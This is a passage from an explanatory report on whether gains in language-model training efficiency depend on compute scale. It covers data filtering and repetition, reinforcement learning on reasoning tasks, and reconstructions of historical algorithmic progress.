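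The 97% also includes the whole MoE gain as scale-dependent, even the part available in small runs. Tian and colleagues' formula gives a 2.9-fold gain at just 10^18 FLOPs, which is more than the constant factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

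## Data filtering and repetition: when the best training set changes with the budget

Developers also save compute by choosing better training text. The best choice depends on the compute budget, because strict filtering leaves less text and a large run has to repeat it.

### From web crawl to training set

Most pretraining text starts out in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers typically reduce it in several steps:

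1. A language filter removes documents that are probably not in English.
2. A repetition filter removes documents in which too many lines, paragraphs or phrases are copies of one another.
3. A stop-word filter removes documents with fewer than two occurrences of words such as "the", "of" and "with".
4. Deduplication removes documents that copy or nearly copy others.
5. A quality classifier scores the remaining documents, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones.
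6. The developer decides how much text to take from each source, such as web pages, code and scientific papers.

Two public recipes appear often in the research. RefinedWeb applies the first three filters and some similar rules. DCLM-Baseline adds deduplication and a classifier that favours documents resembling Reddit explanations and instruction-following examples. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach, in which a language model grades a sample of documents and a method that needs less compute extends those grades to billions of others.

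When the filtered set contains more text than the training run needs, strict filtering has no downside, because it only replaces worse text with better. Once the run needs more text than the filtered set contains, the developer has to repeat good text or add worse text.

### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly text loses value with repetition. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs, or passes through the dataset. Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

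D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. Training for four epochs is worth about 93% as much as training on the same number of fresh tokens, and training for 16 epochs is worth about two thirds as much. Repetition can make a dataset worth at most about 16 times its size. In one test, an 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times had a final loss 0.5% higher than a model that read 178 billion tokens once.

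An invented example shows how this changes the best filter. From a pool of 10 trillion tokens, a strict filter keeps 2% and a loose one keeps 20%. Suppose a strictly filtered token improves a model as much as three unfiltered ones, and a loosely filtered token as much as two. The table gives the value of each training set in trillions of fresh, unfiltered tokens. The budgets assume 20 tokens per parameter.

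| Tokens processed | Budget (FLOPs) | Strict filter | Loose filter | No filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 trillion | 7.5 × 10^24 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 9.6 | 31 | 20 |
| 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10^28 | 9.6 | 64 | 118 |

The strictly filtered set still gives better results when the model trains on its 200 billion tokens ten times. By 100 epochs, the model learns almost nothing more from the set. This is an extreme case of crossing lines, because the CEG of the unfiltered pool over the strict set becomes undefined.

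The budget at which one training set overtakes another depends on the size of the pool. With a pool a tenth as large, each crossing would come at a tenth of the tokens and a hundredth of the compute, so researchers can study the reversal with less compute by shrinking the pool.

### Looser filters for larger budgets

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) showed such a reversal in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The experiments started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps the 10% whose captions best match their images. When training processed 128 million samples, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. After about 450 million samples, when the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair more than 30 times, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results.

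They also divided the pool into quality tiers and estimated each tier's initial usefulness and how fast repetition reduced it. The top 10% was more useful at first, but after four epochs it improved the model less than the tier between 30% and 40%. From these estimates they predicted that a developer should keep the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

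The numbers may not hold for larger pools. CLIP learns by comparing each image with many captions, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size. Goyal and colleagues therefore note that the reversal could come much later in a pool with ten times as many image-caption pairs.

Language models show a similar trend even without repetition. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, introduced BETR, which ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The researchers trained more than 500 models with about 10^19 to 10^22 FLOPs. The best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 FLOPs to an extrapolated 30% at 10^23. Since repetition can't explain this trend, larger models must also benefit from variety or suffer less from poor text.

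### Removing the filter altogether

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether enough compute would eventually make every existing filter harmful. They could not afford to train on the full Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens, so they took a random sample of 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions of it:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
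| --- | --- |
| Stop words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | 45.3% |
| English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% |

Their full set of experiments used dense Transformers with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each dataset, they varied model size and training length to find the lowest loss it could give with any amount of compute. Some runs processed 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs of the raw sample. They tuned weight decay, which limits the damage from repetition, and measured loss on three separate collections: general web pages, educational pages and synthetic text.

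The lowest loss, 3.37, came from training a 1-billion-parameter model on the raw sample. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered sets, and larger models reached that point sooner. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign that it would do better on the raw sample than on the four looser filtered sets. When Mohri and colleagues plotted the best loss at each compute budget, the raw sample went from worst to best as budgets grew.

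DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so it could have done worse just because it had too little text. But the raw sample still did better when Mohri and colleagues gave DCLM-Baseline 100 million tokens. Even the raw sample had less than one unique token per parameter for the largest model in this comparison. The experiment deliberately tests the conditions in the bottom rows of the invented table, where compute is abundant and text is scarce.

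### Adding junk

Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk text to the sample to see how much a model could tolerate. The first was strings of invented words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 random sequences of three to eight letters. The second was new Common Crawl documents with their words in random order.

Both the invented words and the shuffled documents harmed the 15-million-parameter model. As models grew, the invented words did less harm relative to the untouched sample, and the shuffled documents eventually helped. At 330 million parameters, all but one of the mixtures with shuffled text beat the untouched sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception contained eight times as much shuffled text as real text, and its loss was still falling when training stopped.

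Shuffled documents still contain information about which words occur together. A model that sees "France" and "Paris" in the same shuffled document can learn that they are related. The benefit did not extend to the first word of a document, where the model has no context for judging whether the text is shuffled.

### Why size would make filters unnecessary

Mohri and colleagues explain the role of size with a simple linear network that has to learn several unrelated tasks. The network's rank r is the number of independent patterns it can store. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the strength of each pattern in the data, from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

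error = noise + Σ σ_j², summed over every j greater than r

A network with too low a rank leaves out the weakest patterns, and common junk can displace rarer but useful material. With enough rank, the network stores everything and the junk does no harm. The model assumes that the tasks have separate inputs and that data is unlimited, so it illustrates the effect but can't predict how large a real language model needs to be.

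Capacity does not protect a model from false statements that look like true ones. For this case, Mohri and colleagues derive how much a filter improves the loss on a question with one correct answer:

improvement = −log(p + (1 − p)·w/c)

Here p is the share of relevant text that supports the correct answer, c is the share of this correct text that the filter keeps, and w is the share of incorrect text it keeps. Filtering helps only if w is smaller than c. When p is 0.95, even a filter that removes all incorrect text lowers the loss by only 0.05, compared with 0.69 when p is 0.5.

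Common Crawl may be closer to the first case. Mohri and colleagues had GPT-5 mini examine documents related to questions in four MMLU subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics. In each, documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least 12 to 1. But they chose subjects with rare keywords, which made matching documents easier to find, so the check covers little of the web's contested material.

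### The forecast of 10^30 FLOPs

Mohri and colleagues then compared raw text with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. They recorded how long a model had to train on the raw sample to beat the best loss it could reach on the filtered one. With 1 billion parameters, this took about one epoch on the 670-million-token sample, three on 2 billion tokens and ten on 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model trained on raw text beat its best filtered loss on the smallest sample but never on the largest, so larger pools require larger models for raw text to give the lower loss.

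To extrapolate, they fitted two power laws relating pool size to the compute at the crossing point. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assumes four epochs. Both predict that raw text will overtake RefinedWeb on the full 240-trillion-token pool at about 10^30 FLOPs. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs, and ten times the size of the runs projected by 2030 in a forecast they cite.

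The two laws agree on compute but describe very different training runs. Training for four epochs at 10^30 FLOPs implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Training at 600 tokens per parameter with the same compute implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the pool, well past the point where Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition stops helping. Each law is fitted to at most five crossing points, one per model size, and some of those are extrapolated. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample, so the true crossing could easily be at a budget ten times higher or lower.

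Duplicates add further uncertainty. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that near-duplicates made up 33% of DCLM-Baseline when they built it from a small part of the crawl and 83% when they used 20 times as many files. The full crawl therefore contains less distinct text than its token count suggests, while a small random sample has few duplicates. Duplicated pages also tend to pass filters more often, so the filtered set could run out of distinct text sooner than expected, which would move the crossing to a smaller budget. Mohri and colleagues do not expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but they did not test mixture-of-experts models or training after pretraining.

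### Where strict filters still win

At the budgets most developers can afford, filtering still gives a large gain. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the CEG of BETR over no further filtering was 4.7. The baseline data had already been through basic filters like RefinedWeb's, so the gain over raw web text was probably larger. In the largest runs, which used 6 × 10^22 FLOPs to train models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, DCLM-Baseline's filter raised the MMLU score from 54.6% to 63.1%. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also found that their filter improved average results on eight benchmarks for models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, each trained on 172 billion tokens.

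Strictly filtered data can also remain the better choice when repeated many times, given the right settings. Fang and colleagues compared ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline with one epoch of RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger, the same comparison as in the second row of the invented table. DCLM-Baseline gave better results across their range of budgets, provided that they increased weight decay. In a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling the weight decay raised the ten-epoch score from 0.489 to 0.523. Someone who kept the usual weight decay might have wrongly attributed the lower score to the filter.

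This doesn't contradict the findings of Mohri and colleagues, who let models repeat both kinds of text until further repetition brought little improvement. Fang and colleagues themselves expect that when text is much scarcer than compute, repeating DCLM-Baseline many times will probably work less well than making a few passes through RefinedWeb.

The outcome also depends on whether models are compared by loss or by benchmark scores, which can disagree even when every model's loss is measured on the same text. Mohri and colleagues cite work by Saada and colleagues in which a quality classifier improved benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. In Mohri and colleagues' own experiments, benchmark results were noisier than losses but showed roughly the same trends.

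A filter's effect also varies between benchmarks. The DCLM-Baseline filter that raised MMLU by 8.5 points slightly lowered scores on two tests of factual recall, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. A model trained on text that BETR selected to match ten standard benchmarks came first on those ten but third on a separate set of 39. A filter's measured gain may therefore depend partly on how closely the text it selects resembles the benchmark.

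Synthetic text increases the supply of good text, so it could keep filters useful at larger budgets. Nemotron-CC, a web dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion that language models wrote by rephrasing web documents. Its developers rephrased the best documents in five styles and the worst in one. Mohri and colleagues suggest that such data may only raise the budget at which unfiltered text becomes the better choice. But if poor text helps mainly by discouraging memorization, synthetic text may be better at any budget. Muennighoff and colleagues found that computer code could also add to the supply, replacing half of the natural-language text without lowering scores on language tasks.

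### Mixtures that shift with scale

The best proportions of different sources may also depend on the budget. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *AutoScale*, assume that each source i leaves a penalty of β_i·N_i^(−γ_i) after a model has read N_i tokens from it. In the best mixture, one more token from any source brings the same benefit, so

β_i·γ_i·N_i^(−γ_i − 1)

has the same value for every source. A source with a large γ provides most of its benefit early. If two sources have a γ of 0.5 and 0.2, the best amount of the first grows only as the 0.8 power of the best amount of the second. An even split at one budget then becomes 28% to 72% by the time the second source has grown a hundredfold.

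Kang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on mixtures of text from seven sources. They chose one mixture for a run of 0.3 billion tokens and another for 1.2 billion, and each did better than the other at the scale it was chosen for. The best mixtures for small runs contained more Wikipedia and scientific papers, while those for larger runs contained more general web text.

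However, using a mixture chosen at a smaller scale raised perplexity only slightly. At 1.2 billion tokens, the mixture chosen at that scale gave a perplexity of 26.97, compared with 27.09 for the one chosen at 0.3 billion and 28.11 for equal shares. The small-scale mixture therefore kept about 90% of the improvement over equal shares. The difference could be much greater over a thousandfold increase in data, but the largest run in this study used only 10 billion tokens.

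Other researchers disagree about whether mixtures need to change with scale. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) compares two formulas. In the first, the mixture changes only the irreducible part of the loss, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes this as changing the lowest reachable loss without changing how fast loss falls towards it. In the second formula, the mixture also changes the loss added by limited model size and data, so the best mixture changes with scale.

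Shukor and colleagues fitted both formulas to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion. The first formula was more accurate for most of the seven text sources. In a separate test on models trained with both text and images, mixtures chosen with the two formulas performed about equally well. But *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that using a formula in which the effect of the mixture depends on model size led to better mixtures than existing methods did, in models with up to 55 billion total parameters. The best mixture seems likely to shift with scale, but this shift is probably much weaker than the reversal between strict and loose filters.

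### What a small-scale search would select

A researcher with 10^19 FLOPs can train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. If the text comes from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, a filter could discard 99.99% of it and leave more than enough. The model would never train on the same text twice, and it would be too small to absorb much poor text. A search for the best filter at this budget would therefore favour a very strict one, but a frontier run using the same filter could end up repeating the same text dozens of times.

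According to the formula in *AutoScale*, the search would also give too much weight to sources that improve a model quickly at first but then run out of new information. It would also have to rely on easy benchmarks. In the BETR experiments, most datasets did not produce better-than-chance MMLU scores until models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 140 billion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs.

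Whether to remove duplicates may also depend on how many times the data is repeated. Fang and colleagues compared DCLM-Baseline with a version that other researchers had deduplicated across the whole dataset. After one epoch, training on the original gave a higher average score over 22 tasks (55.0 versus 53.3). After ten epochs, the deduplicated version gave a slightly higher average (49.5 versus 49.0), although the original still gave a better score on MMLU.

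Small runs are more reliable for comparing ways of ranking documents than for deciding how many to keep. When BETR and DCLM-Baseline's classifier each kept 10% of the same pool, BETR did better at every budget from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOPs, so a researcher could have found its advantage at the smallest budget.

To find the right filter strictness, a researcher has to shrink the data pool along with the training run, as Mohri and colleagues did. One pass through their smallest sample with a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOPs, which was roughly enough for raw text to overtake RefinedWeb. Their whole study used more than 20,000 H200 GPU-hours. Small experiments can therefore show that looser filters eventually give better results, but researchers still have to extrapolate a long way to find the budget at which this happens for the full web.

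## Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks: gains that need a capable starting model

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at solving problems. The model produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This works best where a program can check the result, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests. If the model never succeeds, training has no successful answers to reinforce, so how much reinforcement learning helps depends on how good the model already is.

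### How a model learns from its own answers

A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often 16.
2. A checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which gives the answer's "advantage".
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

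If one answer out of 16 is correct, the average reward is 0.06. The correct answer then has an advantage of 0.94, and each wrong one has −0.06. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same is true if all 16 are correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a useful group, with both correct and wrong answers, is

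1 − (1 − p)^16 − p^16

| Success rate | Problems that give a useful group | Problems needed per useful group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 625 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 1% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 1.0 |
| 99% | 15% | 6.7 |

A model with a success rate of 0.1% therefore needs about 50 times as many problems as one with a rate of 10% to get the same number of useful groups. When success is rare, starting with a model that succeeds ten times as often cuts the number of problems needed almost tenfold. Raising the success rate from 10% to 50% reduces that number by less than a fifth.

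The table assumes that all problems are equally hard. A model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest also has an average success rate of 10%, but it produces no useful groups.

### A threshold that moves with the budget

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a model needs. They trained small models on records of a puzzle game in which a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. They varied how often the records showed a timely switch to control how often each model would try one, and then trained the models with GRPO.

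Most runs learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the records, none of 90 runs learned it. Training made the switch rarer, because the familiar tool usually worked and kept earning rewards. But with four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when it appeared in 1 in 232 of those decisions.

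The best predictor of whether a model learned was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. Over 400 runs, about 10 such groups gave a 10% chance of learning, 35 gave a 50% chance and 80 gave a 90% chance. The number needed did not detectably change between models with 1.3 million and 85 million parameters. In this game, a larger model would therefore have an advantage only if it succeeded more often to begin with. The figure of 35 is specific to the game and the training method, but the experiment shows that a model that rarely succeeds at first can still learn if it makes enough attempts.

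Language models seem to have the same problem. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a 135-million-parameter model that solved 24 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. After two separate attempts at reinforcement learning, it solved 21 and 16. The drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign of learning. A much larger model can fail in the same way on a harder task. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model tried to fix real software bugs, and only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. The average reward stayed flat even after the developers stabilized training.

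Fine-tuning a model on examples first can raise its success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tried to teach a 7-billion-parameter model a behaviour it initially showed 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only complete success failed at that starting rate, but worked after fine-tuning had raised the rate to 26.6%. Rewarding partial success worked even without fine-tuning. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that several methods designed for models that earn no rewards failed on a simple graph-search task, whereas adding easier problems worked.

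A researcher with little compute can therefore still study reinforcement learning by choosing easier tasks or preparing the model first. However, if the preparation uses examples from a larger model, the small model's success also depends on the compute used to train the larger one, which a count of the small run's FLOPs leaves out.

### Ceilings and speed

Once a model succeeds often enough to learn, the next issue is how far more training can take it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. They measured the pass rate, the average share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

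R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. C here is the compute for reinforcement learning only, in GPU-hours.

The compute-equivalent gain of a new training method depends on which parameter of this curve the method changes. If it only lowers C_mid, the gain is the same at every budget, but if it only raises B, the gain grows with compute. Replacing an older loss function with the one Khatri and colleagues preferred raised B from 1.77 to 2.01, which would make the gain grow by about 30% for every tenfold increase in compute. If the method raises A, the gain is undefined for performance above the old ceiling.

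Increasing the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling, A, from 0.610 to 0.645, but slowed learning. C_mid, the compute needed for half of the eventual improvement, went from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, the model with the shorter limit has made 70% of its eventual improvement after 4,000 GPU-hours, and the other only 12%. If both start with a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.4, the curves cross at around 30,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours. A researcher who compared scores after 4,000 hours would therefore choose the shorter limit. Larger batches also looked worse early on but reached a higher ceiling.

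Other changes mainly affected speed. One was PipelineRL, a system in which some GPUs keep generating answers while others update the model. Training with it reached a similar ceiling sooner because the GPUs spent less time idle. Most of this benefit would not show up in a FLOP count.

Whether a change raises the ceiling or mainly affects speed depends on what else is in the training recipe. Starting from a basic recipe, Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with more precise numbers, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. They later removed this and other improvements one at a time from their finished recipe, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Almost all the ceilings stayed within the margin of error of 0.02, and most of the differences were in speed. The extra precision probably mattered less in the finished recipe because other parts of it already limited the damage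 from numerical errors. But when they repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, the extra precision helped again.

### How well early training predicts later results

In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The later results closely followed the forecast, which had a ceiling of 0.645. For Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours remained accurate to 45,000. These extrapolations are short compared with those for pretraining loss, and they depend heavily on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem.

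In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and code, using almost twice the compute covered by the fits. The curve and the line were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. Beyond that range, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the line, while the other levelled off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. A short run can therefore show which of two methods learns faster, but it can't reliably show which has the higher ceiling.

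### The same method on models of different sizes

These curves compare training methods on a given model, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning becomes more valuable as models grow. Testing that requires applying the same method to models of several sizes.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied one GRPO recipe to seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Even the smallest improved at mathematics. Sorting the training problems from easy to hard probably helped, since it gave weak models some early successes. For each size, the share of wrong answers L fell with compute as

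log L = −k·log C + E

The learning efficiency k was higher for larger models, but the increase flattened beyond 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one at equal compute because it could complete more training steps.

These results suggest a benefit from scale that gradually levels off. However, they count only the compute used for reinforcement learning, not the compute used to pretrain the larger models. The comparison also excludes pretraining compute for Scout, which outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of that model's reinforcement-learning compute.

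Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study both stages in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. They ran reinforcement learning on models of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, with several amounts of pretraining for each size. Even the 20-million-parameter models learned, so this kind of training can work on small models in a narrow domain.

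Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Those pretrained on more tokens also improved faster, while model size had a weaker effect. Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints from the pretraining of a single 1-billion-parameter model. Gains from reinforcement learning may therefore depend more on the amount of pretraining than on the number of parameters.

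### Why the gain is hard to express as a function of compute

Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is rather likely to be strongly scale-dependent, though it calls the evidence inconclusive. One of its two main reasons is that a model needs some successes to learn from. This is well supported for any fixed task, because reinforcement learning on an ordinary budget adds almost nothing below a certain success rate. The other reason is that small models level off at lower scores, which is weaker evidence because larger models also score higher without reinforcement learning.

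Here the compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to match the improvement from reinforcement learning. If pretraining alone adds 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a 10-point improvement from reinforcement learning is a gain of a factor of 10. If the pretraining curve is flatter for large models, the same 10 points correspond to a larger factor there. Showing that the gain grows with scale therefore requires both the pretraining curve and the reinforcement learning results at each scale.

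Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attempted this calculation for early commercial models. It fitted benchmark scores to pretraining compute and used the fit to compare GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Across benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

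This gain was measured at roughly one scale, so it doesn't show whether the gain grows with scale. It also includes the benefit of longer answers. A comparison of two Claude models suggested that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, though Epoch AI had to guess that one model was the other with reasoning training added. At larger scales, it may become impossible to measure the gain by comparing a reasoning model with a pretrained model that matches its score, because there may not be enough text to pretrain one.

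The chess experiment comes closer to providing the data for a CEG function, since it measured FLOPs for every stage at several scales. As the total budget of the 20-million-parameter model grew, the optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. This suggests that reinforcement learning becomes more valuable relative to further pretraining as the budget grows, at least when the model gets one attempt at each puzzle. With 16 attempts and only one success required, reinforcement learning clearly helped the smallest model but barely changed the results of the larger ones, for which more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Whether the gain appears to grow or shrink with scale therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows.

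Cheng and colleagues found a similar conflict in language models. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved more problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition on the first attempt, but fewer when it had 1,024 attempts at each. On BoxNet, a task at which it had rarely succeeded, it improved on both measures.

Forethought adds that the main value of reinforcement learning is probably better performance on unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed measure. Results on transfer to other tasks vary widely so far. Tan and colleagues found almost no transfer from mathematics to other subjects, and their larger models got worse at logic puzzles. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, one improved while the other got worse on many other tasks. A CEG function based on mathematics scores could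 therefore be accurate for mathematics and still misrepresent how the overall value of reinforcement learning changes with scale.

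## How much of measured progress depends on scale

The savings from individual methods should add up to the progress of the whole field. Researchers have usually estimated that total by comparing finished models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* collected results for more than 400 models and analysed the roughly 231 with known size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on standard test texts. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months).

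The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues quote from this work corresponds to about 9.6 years of progress at that rate. Eleven years would give a gain of more than 90,000-fold.

### A trend with time as its driver

Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make a model behave as though it were larger and had more training data:

N_eff = N·e^(a·t)

D_eff = D·e^(b·t)

L = A₁/N_eff^p + A₂/D_eff^q

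Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are constants. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows as e^((a + b)·t) and doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years. Every model published in the same year gets the same multiplier, whatever its compute budget, so all progress is a parallel shift as defined earlier.

A scale-dependent method violates this assumption. Steve Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, invent nothing more, and keep training larger models until the Transformer's advantage is ten times what it was. By 2025 a researcher using this approach would find a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, or about 39% a year, even though the algorithms had not changed since 2018.

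One commenter on Byrnes's essay doubts that the error would occur, because the dataset contains Transformers of many sizes from each year after 2018. If later Transformers were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the commenter argues, the fit should show no progress. This would hold if the fit had a separate exponent for Transformers, but the version Ho and colleagues chose has one pair of exponents for all designs and years. Fitting it to a mixture of LSTMs and Transformers gives an exponent somewhere between the two. Large Transformers do better than this exponent predicts, and because the largest models are mostly the latest, the surplus ends up in the time term.

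Among roughly 90 versions of their formula, Ho and colleagues tried three with different kinds of exponents, including exponents that change over time. These three explained 88% to 91% of the variation in held-out results, compared with about 91% for the chosen version. We therefore can't tell from the historical data whether progress came from steady invention or from a few inventions with growing returns.

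The size of the possible error is easier to estimate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Under the scaling laws fitted to LSTMs and Transformers, that growth alone raises the Transformer's measured gain by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The overall trend, in which the compute needed halves every 8 months, is a factor of 2.8 a year. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer's growing gain could therefore account for about half of the trend, if the LSTM fits hold at such large budgets.

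### Rebuilding the total from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the total from its parts. They combined their own experiments, the formula for the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, and a published estimate for mixture-of-experts models. At the 2023 frontier of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, they got:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
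| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and newer Transformer components | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two rows are scale-dependent and make up the 88% mentioned earlier. At 10^16 FLOPs, the same reconstruction gives only about a 20-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues note that hardware following Moore's law would have improved about 32-fold in ten years, so for someone training very small models, better chips may have mattered more than better algorithms.

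The 352 is close to the gain of 365 calculated earlier for an LSTM with the frontier budget, but only by coincidence. The 352 compares the LSTM with an old-style Transformer of the wrong size, and it appears to give the frontier budget to the Transformer. With the budget assigned that way, the printed scaling laws give about 1,400 for the first two rows combined, close to the paper's 1,309. If the LSTM had the frontier budget instead, they would give only about 230, and the total would be around 600.

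The split between the first two rows is also less certain than their product. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gap between the LSTM and a well-sized Transformer, then used the allocation formula to divide it between the two rows. The refitted constants suggest a smaller gain from Chinchilla's rule, which would increase the Transformer's share without changing the total.

The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues left out better data, a factor of up to 3 by their estimate, and better tokenizers, a factor of 1.68, because they considered both estimates too uncertain. Including them would bring the total to about 17,000. Its agreement with 22,000 is weak evidence for the reconstruction, because the total is very sensitive to the LSTM and Transformer exponents.

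It is also unclear whether better data belongs in this sum. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed test texts, mostly Wikipedia articles. Byrnes argues that better training data barely lowers loss on such texts, even when it greatly improves answers to benchmark questions. If so, better data can't explain much of the gap in a trend measured by loss.

The two approaches give similar values for each major change at the time it arrived. Ho and colleagues put the switch to Transformers at a factor of about 60, and Gundlach and colleagues' fits give 77 at 2017 budgets. For Chinchilla's rule, Ho and colleagues calculated a gain of 2 to 4 at the frontier, and Gundlach and colleagues' fits give 3.7. The approaches differ in how they count the growth in these gains afterwards.

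### The same models, measured against two references

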